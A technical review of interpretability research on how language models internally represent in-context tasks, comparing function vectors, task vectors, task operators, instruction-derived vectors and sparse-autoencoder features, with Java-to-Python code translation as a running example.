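A function vector is an average over many prompts, so it doesn't show what each demonstration adds. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took the vector from one prompt at a time, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. To isolate the contribution of one demonstration, they let the last token attend only to that demonstration and the new input. They then tried to rebuild the vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

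v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_nv_n

Here v_i is the vector from demonstration i alone. The weights depend on a demonstration's position and are the same for every prompt in a batch. The rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Adding the rebuilt vectors to bare prompts also recovered most of the effect.

Some demonstrations are more informative than others. Suppose the running example had no language labels. The lines `message = ""` and `value = 5` are valid in both Python and Ruby, but `class MyClass:` and `def do_something():` can only be Python, because Ruby has no colon there. Wang and colleagues built comparable prompts from simpler tasks, in which two thirds of the demonstrations fitted more than one rule. The function-vector heads attended more to the demonstrations that fitted only one rule.

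Wang and colleagues traced this preference to the keys, the vectors that an attention head compares with the current token to compute its weights. When they replaced the keys of ambiguous demonstrations with keys from unambiguous ones, the preference disappeared and the weights depended mostly on position. Letting the demonstrations attend to each other made the preference stronger. They also swapped keys and queries separately from the information that heads pass on, and found that better-directed attention was the most consistent source of improvement.

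So the vector is close to an average of what single demonstrations suggest, but the model gives more weight to demonstrations that make the task clear. In a code prompt, lines with distinctive syntax would probably contribute most to identifying the target language. But easy word tasks have only one thing to identify, while a translation prompt also conveys conventions such as the change from `doSomething` to `do_something`. A weighted sum could lose a convention that only one demonstration shows.

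### What one vector can't express

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, derived a more specific limit. They conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like one demonstration, formed by blending the real ones. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, a prompt with only one demonstration gives the model a very restricted rule for turning inputs into outputs:

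W = y\* x\*ᵀ

Here x\* and y\* are the input and output of the blended demonstration, and W is the matrix the model applies to a new input. For any input z, Wz equals y\* multiplied by the number x\*·z, so every output lies along the direction of y\*.

Some tasks work both ways, such as swapping the case of a letter, where "a" becomes "A" and "A" becomes "a". If x and y stand for the two letters, the rule has to satisfy Wx = y and Wy = x. Both outputs lie along y\*, so y must be a multiple of x, say y = cx. Then Wy = cWx = cy = c²x. This must equal x, so c can only be 1 or −1. The rule can therefore copy a vector or reverse its sign, but it can't swap two arbitrary vectors.

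LLaMA 7B behaved much as the proof predicts. With a task vector, it got 91% right when turning lower case into upper case and 99% right in reverse, but only 55% when the task was to swap whichever case it received. In the swap task, it could produce the right letter, but the case was almost random. With ordinary demonstrations, it swapped the case correctly every time. With a task vector, it also got 98% right on copying and 73% on antonyms, compared with 83% on antonyms with demonstrations. Dong and colleagues explain the antonym result by treating opposites as vectors of opposite sign, which is at best a rough description. Real models also aren't linear, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them, though it did predict which tasks would fail.

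The limit probably isn't a lack of room in the activations. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) reports training a single vector directly instead of extracting it from a prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one such vector of 4,096 numbers made the model perform up to nine tasks on the same input with no measurable loss. Choosing between two opposite rules is a different requirement, but the result suggests that vectors extracted from prompts use only part of their capacity.

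Tasks whose output depends on the input piece by piece cause more serious trouble. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from an exact equation for what demonstrations do to the output u of an attention head:

u = w u′ + b

Here u′ is the output the head would have if the demonstrations were hidden, w is the share of its attention on other tokens, and b is what the demonstrations add to its output. If a head puts 60% of its attention on the demonstrations, w is 0.4. The researchers' task operator stores average values of w and b for every head, at every layer and type of position, and applies them to a prompt without demonstrations. Since w multiplies the head's current output, the size of the change depends on the new input, whereas a function vector only adds a fixed amount.

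These are their results for Qwen3 8B:

| Task | Eight demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word translation | 68.8% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 67.2% |
| Changing to upper case | 100% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Reversing a list | 67.2% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% |
| Removing duplicates | 76.6% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 61.2% | 26.0% | 22.4% | 50.6% |

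Function vectors did fairly well at removing duplicates in this model, but in Llama 3.1 8B they reached only 2.3%, against 37.5% with demonstrations.

The operator changes far more of the model than a single vector does, so the comparison doesn't show that dependence on the input explains the whole gain. With the operator, Qwen3 4B reversed 39% of lists correctly. This fell to 8% when Xiong and colleagues applied the operator only to the fixed parts of the prompt, and not to the list items or the tokens the model was writing. The number of places where the operator was applied therefore mattered a lot for reversal, but the same restriction didn't lower accuracy on the upper-case task.

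Xiong and colleagues did not test code, but translating a Java loop into Python seems closer to reversing a list than to changing a word to upper case, because each part of the Python line depends on a particular part of the Java line. A single vector at the end of the prompt might be enough to make a model write Python, but it is much less likely to hold everything that demonstrations contribute to a long translation.

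A model with a task vector can also be highly accurate and still behave differently from one with demonstrations. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, therefore compared the probabilities that the model gives to every possible label in classification tasks under each condition. Across four ways of extracting vectors, accuracy was generally higher when the two sets of probabilities agreed more closely. They then replaced the fixed vector with a linear function of the model's activation on the new input, which improved average accuracy by 9.2% over existing methods. This supports the view that fixed vectors leave out something that depends on the input, even in classification.

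A model could also spread task information over several directions. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for a small set of directions in Llama 3 8B that carries the relation in prompts about facts. They corrupted the prompts and restored only the part of the residual stream in these directions. Restoring 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring all the others recovered none. The prompts covered several relations, so a single relation may need fewer dimensions. Tang and colleagues note that the result doesn't identify the whole mechanism.

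### Recognising a known task or learning a new one

Capitals, antonyms and French words are familiar from training, so a vector for one of these tasks may only select something the model can already do. Sia and colleagues treat in-context learning as task recognition in this sense. In task learning, the model would instead use the demonstrations to work out a rule it had not seen in training. Translating Java to Python probably relies mostly on recognition, but a prompt that introduces a private or newly invented language would require some learning.

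*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) studied the difference in small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data. In one experiment, each sequence was a series of rolls of a biased die, and the model had to infer the bias. For dice it had seen in training, its activations contained a mixture of task vectors, one for each die. The weights in the mixture roughly matched the probability of each die given the rolls so far.

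In a made-up example, a model is trained equally often on two dice. Die A rolls a six half of the time and die B a tenth of the time. After a single six, the probability of die A is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%, so the mixture is about 83% vector A and 17% vector B. After two sixes, it is about 96% vector A.

Suppose a new die rolls a six 30% of the time, with its other faces again equally likely. A model that can only choose between the dice it has learned will, after many rolls, assign nearly all the probability to die A, which fits slightly better than B, and will keep giving a six a 50% chance. A model that counts how often each face comes up would reach 30%. Yan and colleagues found that their transformers could also do this, but only after training on a wide enough variety of dice. The transformers represented the information for new dice in directions almost perpendicular to those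 of the known task vectors.

If large models work in the same way, a vector extracted from familiar tasks would miss what they use for unfamiliar ones, but there is less evidence that they do. In 12 pretrained models, Yan and colleagues found that task information is concentrated in the middle layers, which agrees with the masking experiments. In one of their tests on a large model, the mixture weights followed the accumulating evidence much as probabilities would. The whole description failed when the hidden task was a long string of balanced brackets scattered among random tokens, because the activations did not settle into stable task vectors. Reading code routinely involves matching brackets that are far apart, though in real code they are not scattered at random.

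Large models can follow patterns they have not memorised. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested the Pythia models on sequences of random tokens whose patterns are very unlikely to occur in the training data. The models could continue the patterns, but they did worse when the tokens were rare. A procedure that works on any symbol would do equally well with rare and common tokens. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but less than a general algorithm of this kind. If the same holds for code, replacing common variable names with rare ones could make a translation worse even though the program's behaviour is unchanged.

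*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that a model may encode new meanings learned from the prompt in its activations but be unable to use them flexibly. Models that write out their reasoning partly overcame this problem. Finding a new rule in a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model can apply it.

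## Do instructions and examples produce the same task representation?

The task vectors and function vectors described so far come from demonstrations, but most people who want code translated write an instruction. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from both demonstrations and written instructions and compared them. They used 12 models from the Llama and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and about 50 simple tasks, none of which involved code. The tasks included giving antonyms, picking the animal out of a list, and translating single English words into French, German or Spanish.

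### A prompt that contains no task

Todd and colleagues used demonstrations with shuffled answers as an uninformative prompt to find the attention heads that produce a function vector. An instruction can't be made uninformative in the same way, because words like "Spanish translation of English word" reveal the task in any order. Deleting the instruction removes that information but also changes the length of the prompt.

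Davidson and colleagues instead replaced each instruction with text of about the same length and about the same probability under the model. They did this in three ways, shown here for the antonym instruction "Create an opposing term":

| Replacement | Example |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | "Success bearings line example" |
| A fragment of Wikipedia | "Based in Toledo ," |
| An instruction for another task | "Provide the plural version" |

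They chose the random tokens one position at a time. For each token wᵢ of the real instruction, they drew a replacement w̃ᵢ from the tokens that were about as likely to follow the random text so far:

P(w̃ᵢ | w̃₁ … w̃ᵢ₋₁) ≈ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

For instance, if the model gave "opposing" a probability of 1% after "Create an", its replacement would be a token with a probability of about 1% after the first two random tokens.

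The three replacements remove slightly different information. An instruction for another task isolates the specific task better than random tokens or Wikipedia fragments do, because it still contains a request. In code, "Translate this Java code into Rust" would be an especially close replacement for "Translate this Java code into Python", since only the target language differs. In the simple tasks, the three replacements picked out similar heads, and Davidson and colleagues averaged the results.

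The rest of the procedure follows the one for demonstrations. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, wrote the instructions after seeing examples of each task, and the researchers kept the five that worked best. They then built a vector from the 20 heads with the largest effects and added it at a fixed layer to prompts with no instructions or demonstrations.

### Mostly different heads

In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. With the written instructions in the prompt, the versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B post-trained to follow instructions got 83% and 85% right. The vectors therefore captured much of what an instruction does, but not all. Davidson and colleagues were surprised that the vectors worked so well, because people can word the same task in so many ways.

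The heads behind these vectors were mostly not the ones behind the demonstration vectors:

| Model, base and post-trained | Heads in the model | Shared among the top 20 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 4 | 0.4 |

The overlap is small but well above chance, so the two mechanisms are not wholly separate either.

Instructions also spread their effect over more heads than demonstrations do. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the top 10 demonstration heads had on average 2.7 times the effect of the top 10 instruction heads. Across the top 100 of each kind, the ratio fell to 1.8. The comparison prompts may explain part of the gap, since shuffled demonstrations mislead the model while an irrelevant sentence does not.

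Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors by taking the heads found with one kind of prompt and averaging their outputs on the other kind. Vectors that used instruction heads and their outputs on demonstrations usually worked better than the reverse. The researchers take this as a sign that learning from demonstrations is more basic, and that instructions rely on heads that play a minor role in that learning.

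Their measurements of single heads support this less clearly. In the post-trained 8B model, instruction heads had an average effect of 0.0037 in demonstration prompts, and demonstration heads had one of 0.0019 in instruction prompts. But the leading heads generally have larger effects in demonstration prompts. Instruction heads had 25% of the effect of the heads chosen for demonstration prompts, while demonstration heads had 28% of the effect of those chosen for instruction prompts. The demonstration heads' share was also larger in the other three models.

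### Adding both vectors

If the two vectors carry different information, adding both should help more than adding either one alone. Adding both did help more in three of the four main models. The exception was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where the fixed layer seems to have been a poor choice.

However, when Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice, some models did about as well as with both vectors, so some of the gain must come from a stronger push in roughly the right direction. Doubling a vector helped less when the researchers chose the best layer for each model, so the two vectors may still carry some complementary information.

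Averaging the two vectors avoids this problem, because an average is no longer than the longer of the two. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested this in Idefics2, a model that takes both images and text, on six tasks such as naming the capital of the country in a picture. A task vector from an instruction worked as well as one from five text examples, and the average of the two improved on the example vector by 18%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction may define the task more cleanly while the examples show the expected form of the answer, but averaging two noisy estimates of the same thing would also help.

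Luo and colleagues conclude that instructions and examples lead to similar task vectors. But different attention heads could have produced those vectors, because a task vector doesn't show which heads produced it.

### Evidence for a shared part

The strongest evidence against a complete separation comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They looked for attention heads whose output, read with the logit lens, names the task. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, one such head produces "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The head could be copying from the word "city" in the first prompt, but the second doesn't contain that word. When the task is to name a product's maker, the same head produces "companies".

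Across 17 simple tasks, instructions and examples shared 73% of these heads on average. In the same model, Davidson and colleagues found only 4 of 20 heads in common, but they measured something different. They ranked heads by their effect on the answer, averaged over all tasks. Yang and colleagues listed heads separately for each task, including any head with a suitable word among its top ten in at least 10% of prompts. A model could easily have shared heads that name the task and other, more specialised heads with larger effects on the answer.

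The shared heads affect the answer. Yang and colleagues saved the heads' average outputs from prompts with instructions or examples, then inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Once scaled up, outputs from either source raised accuracy by similar amounts, but outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not raise it. The heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so they are only part of the mechanism.

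Two prompts can also activate the same heads to different degrees. Llama's accuracy on the antonym task varied by up to a factor of four depending on how the task was worded, and the shared heads were generally more active in prompts that the model answered correctly. Strengthening those heads corrected some of the failures. A difference in accuracy between instructions and examples therefore doesn't by itself show that the model represents the task differently.

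Even two sets of examples can produce different function vectors if their layouts differ. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters both word pairs and multiple-choice questions, and extracted function vectors from each format. The two vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular. In a test with the word "salty", the antonym vector from word pairs made "sweet" more likely, while the one from multiple-choice questions mainly made an opening bracket more likely.

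Some of the difference between instruction and demonstration vectors could likewise come from layout. But layout wouldn't explain why the heads differ, because Opiełka and colleagues still found the same function-vector heads when they copied activations between the two layouts.

They also found other heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in any layout. Vectors from these heads raised the probability of "sweet" whether they came from word pairs in English, word pairs in French or multiple-choice questions. But the vectors had little effect on a prompt that contained no examples of the relation, so they seem able to strengthen a task already present but not to start one.

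### Where the instruction is stored

Davidson and colleagues measured heads only at the last token of the prompt, but a model can process an instruction earlier. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) looked at the full stop or colon that ends the instruction, which comes before the input. It used OLMo 2 models and pairs of tasks with the same inputs, such as giving an animal's typical colour and saying whether it can fly.

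Bigoulaeva and colleagues replaced the instruction with a single filler token and copied the residual stream from the end of the real instruction into it, at one or more layers. This made the right answer rank higher among the model's predictions. Copying two layers together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. In a made-up example, the right answer starts in 20th place, which scores 1/20, or 0.05. Copying layer 3 or layer 7 alone moves it to 10th place, a gain of 0.05 each, while copying both moves it to 2nd place, a gain of 0.45. They found the same pattern in the model's raw scores, so it doesn't come only from using ranks.

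Tests that restore one component at a time miss components that have an effect only in combination. This could be one reason Davidson and colleagues found small, scattered effects for instructions.

With demonstrations, the useful position seems to be different. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that in Qwen3 models, effective function vectors tend to appear only at certain colons in the prompt. Comparing the two kinds of prompt at a single position could therefore exaggerate the difference between them. The order of the instruction and the code also matters. Bigoulaeva and colleagues always put the instruction first, but people often paste their code and then write "translate this to Python", in which case the model processes the code before the instruction.

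### What post-training changes

OLMo 2's developers released versions of the model from several stages of training, so researchers can see when instruction vectors become effective. Davidson and colleagues found that these vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers to instructions, and again after preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference. Demonstration vectors already worked well in the base model.

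With the five best instructions for each task, the base model still got 82% right, compared with 84% for the final version. So post-training made the vectors much more effective but barely changed performance on these simple tasks. Perhaps the base model relies on something that a sum of 20 head outputs doesn't capture.

Instruction vectors from post-trained models were almost as effective in the base versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B as in the post-trained models. They gave little or no benefit in the Llama 3.2 base models. So at least three base models could already carry out a task when given a suitable vector, but were worse than their post-trained versions at producing one from an instruction.

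Bigoulaeva and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their experiments, base models formed distinct activations at the end of the instruction, and a simple classifier could tell the tasks apart from them with over 98% accuracy. Based on tracing attention in models with 1 billion parameters, they argue that post-training enables these activations to select the right later computation. The two accounts would be consistent if post-training mainly improved the transfer of information from the end of the instruction to the end of the prompt, but neither study tested this.

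Work on other behaviours suggests that post-training mostly adjusts existing heads. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere and Ranka, 2026) studied what models do when the prompt contradicts a fact they learned in training. Across three model families, 60 to 82% of the components involved were the same before and after post-training.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares heads that retrieve answers and users' opinions in the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The strongest late heads had almost the same effect in both versions, but the strongest early heads had more than twice the effect in the post-trained version. This resembles Davidson and colleagues' finding that instruction heads were in earlier layers in post-trained models than in base models.

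*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports that the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 9B have similar activations on web text but diverge in later layers on instructions. Stronger early heads could cause this later difference, because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so the result need not contradict the point above.

### From word tasks to code

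In a rare test with code, Yang and colleagues gave Llama programming problems in Python and JavaScript and looked for heads that name the language. One head in layer 9 produced "Python" for the Python problems and "JavaScript" for the JavaScript ones. When they moderately strengthened the "Python" heads during a JavaScript problem, the model switched to Python 90% of the time, but when they strengthened them too much, it only repeated "Python".

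These heads can evidently set the output language. But the model was writing new code, so the experiment doesn't show that the heads help it preserve an existing program's behaviour.

In the running example, such heads would probably be active with either kind of prompt, because "Python" appears both in the labels of the demonstrations and in the instruction "translate this to Python". Other parts of the mechanism are less likely to be shared, since only the demonstrations require the model to infer the relation and show conventions such as `do_something`.

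A feature found with the four pairs might therefore help the model infer the relation and stay inactive when a user asks directly for a translation. Ablating it would then make the model fail on the prompt with the four pairs without affecting its response to the direct request.

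## Which sparse features carry in-context tasks?

Such an ablation requires a feature to ablate, and a whole task vector is too coarse for this. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, used SAEs to split task vectors into features, mainly in Gemma 1 2B, an 18-layer model.

The experiments used 23 tasks with very short answers. The tasks included recalling facts such as capitals, changing the form of a verb, giving antonyms, picking an item from a list of four, and translating single words between English and French, Spanish or Italian. None involved code.

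### Why an SAE gives a cluttered result

Kharlapenko and colleagues built each task vector by averaging the residual stream at the arrows in prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small". They then passed the vector through the SAE for the same layer to find its active features. In the layers where task vectors worked best, this gave more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task. The SAE's reconstruction of the vector was also noticeably worse than the original at making the model perform the task.

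Part of the problem is that an SAE is trained on single activations, while a task vector is an average of many. For example, 16 activations might each contain an antonym feature with strength 6 and a feature for a different word with strength 8. Their average contains the antonym feature at 6 and all 16 word features at 0.5, so an SAE trained on activations with two active features receives an input with 17.

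The clutter was worse in Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. *Extracting SAE task features for ICL*, a 2024 post, describes these first experiments. A typical task vector had about 100 active features, and in some cases the strongest 30 or so were features that fire on a large share of all text. For translating English words into Spanish, the vector rebuilt from its features had almost no effect. The researchers also tried a standard method for describing a vector with a small, fixed number of features, but it could not keep that number low and the effect on the task high at the same time.

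### Task vector cleaning

Their solution, task vector cleaning, chooses features by what they do to the model's answers. It has three steps:

1. Pass the task vector through the SAE and keep the resulting feature strengths as starting weights θ.
2. Rebuild a vector from θ, add it to the residual stream at the arrow in prompts without demonstrations, and measure how badly the model predicts the right answers.
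3. Adjust θ to reduce that error and the total size of the weights, then repeat from step 2.

The quantity to minimise is

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ × (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … )

Here L_task is the negative log-probability of the right answers, and λ sets how much the method penalises active features. The SAE and the language model stay fixed, and only the weights change.

Suppose λ is 0.01 and a rebuilt vector has an antonym feature with weight 10, a feature for repeated patterns with weight 4 and a weather feature with weight 2. The penalty is 0.01 × 16 = 0.16. If L_task is 1.00, the total is 1.16. Removing the weather feature lowers the penalty by 0.02, so if it raises L_task by only 0.005, the total falls to 1.145 and the method drops the feature. Removing the antonym feature would lower the penalty by 0.10, but if it raised L_task by 1.5, the method would keep the feature. In practice the method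 shrinks the weights gradually and doesn't test the features one at a time.

Kharlapenko and colleagues cleaned task vectors by adjusting the weights on 24 input-answer pairs, and evaluated the result on another 24. On Gemma 1 2B, this took 100 to 200 steps, or about 40 seconds per task. Across Gemma 1 2B, Phi-3 and two sizes of Gemma 2, cleaning removed 50 to 80% of the active features while keeping the task vector's effect. In the early Phi-3 experiments, it reduced about 100 features to 8 to 15.

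Cleaned vectors often worked better than the originals. In Phi-3, the researchers took the vector for translating single English words into Spanish and used it on whole sentences. Cleaning reduced the error from 18.1 to 14.7, although it used no sentence pairs. This result is useful, but it also reveals a weakness in using the method to explain the model. L(θ) doesn't reward staying close to the original vector, so the method can find features that make the model perform the task well even if the model doesn't rely on them when it has demonstrations.

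*Extracting SAE task features for ICL* rates the method's faithfulness to the original task vector as low, but gives some evidence that the method uses the model's own mechanism. Inserting a cleaned vector in an early layer of Phi-3 produced many of the features that normally appear in the task vector at layer 18, with more weight on the task-related ones. The method failed when it started from random weights, so the original task vector must contribute something that the training pairs alone don't.

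### Execution features and detection features

The cleaned vectors contained what Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features, which fire just before the model has to perform the task. The antonym feature, for example, fires in ordinary text at the "and" in "hot and cold", before "cold" appears.

To find where such features fire in prompts, the researchers added up each feature's activation over all tokens of a given type. They later found a second group, task-detection features, which fire when an example of the task is complete. The averages across all tasks were:

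| Token type | Execution features | Detection features |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| Output, such as "cold" | 6.5% | 96.8% |
| Input, such as "hot" | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| New line | 0.5% | 0.01% |

The execution features were clearest in layer 12 and the detection features in layers 10 and 11. This order fits a process in which the model first recognises the task in the completed examples and then uses that information at the next arrow. For a prompt with two antonym pairs and a new word, the process would go roughly as follows:

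| Token | What happens |
|---|---|
| hot | Both features are mostly inactive. |
| → | There is no completed example yet, so the prompt gives little reason to expect an antonym. |
| cold | The pair is complete, and the detection feature fires. |
| big | Both features are mostly inactive. |
| → | Attention brings information from "cold", and the execution feature fires. |
| small | The detection feature fires again. |
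| fast | Both features are mostly inactive. |
| → | The execution feature fires, and later layers use it together with "fast" to produce "slow". |

The percentages combine all arrows in a prompt, so they don't show how much stronger the execution feature becomes with each example, or whether one feature causes the other. To test for causation, Kharlapenko and colleagues paired the strongest detection feature for each task with the strongest execution feature, removed the detection feature's direction from the model's activations, and measured the execution feature again. The execution feature became substantially weaker in most tasks.

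During this test, the researchers kept the attention weights fixed at their values from the normal run. The result therefore shows that attention carries information from the completed examples to the arrow, but not whether the detection features also influence where the heads attend. Such an influence would matter because Wang and colleagues found that heads in Gemma 2 2B attend more to the demonstrations that make a task clear.

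The link was weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and changing a verb to its "-ing" form. The strongest detection feature for professions fires on words such as "journalist", which covers only one profession. For some tasks, the researchers found several narrow detection features instead of a general one, which they attribute to the limited capacity of their SAEs. If so, removing only one would leave the others to activate the execution feature.

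Steering gave further causal evidence. For execution features, the researchers added one feature's direction at the arrow of a prompt without demonstrations. Detection features need a completed example to act on, so the researchers inserted a meaningless pair, "X → Y", and added the direction at "Y". In both cases, most features mainly helped one task, though some also helped similar tasks. The published comparison looks tidier than the raw data because the researchers set small effects to zero and left out features with weak effects on every task.

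Subtracting execution features from prompts with 32 demonstrations had less specific effects. Subtracting features unrelated to a task often hurt performance on it considerably, perhaps partly because the changes were large enough to disrupt the model in general. The evidence that execution features can start a task is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model needs them for that task in particular.

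The labels are also more specific than the features themselves. The execution feature for changing verbs into the past tense fires wherever a past-tense verb is likely to come next, not only after a present-tense verb. A detection feature for the country-to-capital task fires on capital cities even when the text doesn't mention the country. *Extracting SAE task features for ICL* interprets such features as encoding something broader, like "predict the most suitable capital here".

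In the Java-to-Python prompt, detection features would probably appear at the ends of the Python lines and execution features at the last "Python:". But by analogy with the past-tense feature, a feature at the last "Python:" could mean only that Python code comes next. In that case, it would fire just as strongly before a Python program unrelated to the Java line.

Detection features fire on completed pairs, and a written instruction contains none, so something else would have to activate the execution feature. Kharlapenko and colleagues studied only prompts with demonstrations, so their results don't identify what that would be.

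One antonym feature in Phi-3 fires on code. Among the passages that activated it most was `let likes = []; let hates`, which declares one JavaScript variable and then begins another with the opposite name. The feature evidently isn't limited to prose, but choosing an antonym is a language task even when the word names a variable.

### A feature for translation and another for the language

The translation tasks were the main exception to the rule that each feature helps one task. In Gemma 1 2B, the tasks that translate from English into French, Spanish and Italian had one execution feature in common. It fires in ordinary text where an English phrase is about to be followed by a version in another language, such as "Judgment Staff" followed by its Japanese name. Another feature fires before an English explanation of a foreign phrase, as in "joie de vivre (joy of life)". (The 2025 paper at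 one point says that the tasks translating *into* English share the first feature, but this is probably a slip, as the feature's label and the earlier post both say the opposite.)

A feature for "switch from English to another language" can't determine whether the model writes French or Spanish. The cleaned vectors in *Extracting SAE task features for ICL* also contained features that fire on foreign text, and the researchers believe that these specify the language. This is plausible, but the paper describes them as active on any foreign text, and a feature that responds equally to all languages could not select one. Swapping only these features between the French and Spanish vectors would directly test whether they determine the output language. The steering experiments tested features one at a time, so they don't test this swap.

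If code translation had the same structure, a model would have one feature for "rewrite this in another programming language" and another for "Python". It could use the first for both Java-to-Rust and Java-to-Python. This hypothesis is attractive because the model wouldn't need a separate feature for every pair of languages, but these results are for single words in four human languages.

Even between human languages, a feature that appears in several translation tasks may not be useful in all of them. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) tests this in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B. In each model, 22 features recurred across four combinations of languages, but only one improved translation quality in the large majority of 23 language settings when strengthened. The experiments changed one feature at a time, so some of the other 21 may still contribute in combination.

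### How much of the task the features explain

To see how detection and execution features fit into the rest of the model, Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for circuits, meaning sets of features that together perform a task. They included features from the residual stream and from attention outputs. For the feed-forward blocks, they used transcoders, networks similar to SAEs that predict a block's output from its input.

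They counted each combination of a feature and a token type as one node, so an antonym feature at arrows is a different node from the same feature at outputs. This let them switch off a feature at one kind of token and leave it on elsewhere. Testing every node separately would take too long, so they estimated each node's importance by multiplying the feature's strength by the rate at which the model's score changes with that strength.

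They then kept only the most important nodes, set the others to zero and calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's score on the task, C is the circuit, M is the complete model and ∅ is the model with all the candidate nodes switched off. In a made-up example, the average log-probability of the right answer is −0.5 with the complete model, −2.5 with the circuit and −5.5 with the candidate nodes off, so the faithfulness is 3 / 5, or 0.6.

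On average across tasks, circuits of 500 nodes also recovered about 60% of the performance that the model lost when all the nodes were ablated. Only 10 to 60 nodes were needed for the same score when the researchers restricted the ablation to layers 11 and 12. So a few features may be enough to carry the task through these two layers, but the model needs many more to use it.

The researchers had to remove several hundred nodes to badly impair a model's performance on a task, whereas removing a few dozen had been enough in earlier work on smaller models and simpler tasks. One reason may be that several features can fill the same role. The researchers often found more than one detection or execution feature for a task, so a model could lose its clearest antonym feature and still give antonyms.

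The circuits were fairly specific to their tasks. The researchers removed the most important nodes for one task until faithfulness on that task fell to 0.3, then tested all the other tasks. Most were barely affected. The exceptions were similar tasks, such as two translation tasks, or naming a person's language and naming a place's language. This is consistent with the shared translation feature, but it doesn't show that this feature is what the circuits have in common.

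Kharlapenko and colleagues searched only layers 10 to 17. They left out the earlier layers partly because these mostly process individual words, and partly because their estimates of a node's importance were unreliable there. This may not lose much for tasks on single words, but it would be a serious omission for code, since a model might well work out what a Java loop does in the layers they skipped.

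### Features that several tasks share

Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for features specific to each task. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues instead asked which features are active almost every time a model performs a task, and whether different tasks share them. They studied the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with three SAE designs, each with about 65,000 features: the older ReLU design, which sets negative scores to zero; TopK; and Matryoshka Batch TopK, a variant of TopK with smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

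The four tasks were:

- continuing a random sequence of words that had appeared earlier in the prompt;
- giving the label that the prompt attaches to certain trigger words;
- applying a rule about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin";
- translating a word, for example from English into German, after an instruction and several demonstrations.

For each task, the researchers built 50,000 prompts from 1,000 templates or sets of demonstrations, and used only prompts that the model answered correctly. They selected a feature if it was active at the last token in at least 90% of all prompts. For at least 90% of the templates, it also had to be active there in at least 90% of the template's prompts. This excludes features that respond only to particular words.

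They then switched off all the selected features for a task at the last token. Accuracy was 100% beforehand, because they had kept only correct answers. The table gives the number of selected features and the accuracy without them:

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a sequence | 5 features, 95.7% | 5 features, 65.1% | 4 features, 64.3% |
| Label for trigger words | 25 features, 76.5% | 9 features, 18.4% | 14 features, 19.9% |
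| Invented rule | 78 features, 71.3% | 22 features, 47.1% | 20 features, 17.9% |
| Word translation | 27 features, 89.9% | 14 features, 72.9% | 16 features, 66.0% |

For comparison, switching off the same number of other, similarly active features left accuracy between 92.1% and 98.7% on average. The selected features therefore matter for the tasks. But with every design, the model still translated at least about two thirds of the words correctly, so much of this ability doesn't depend on them.

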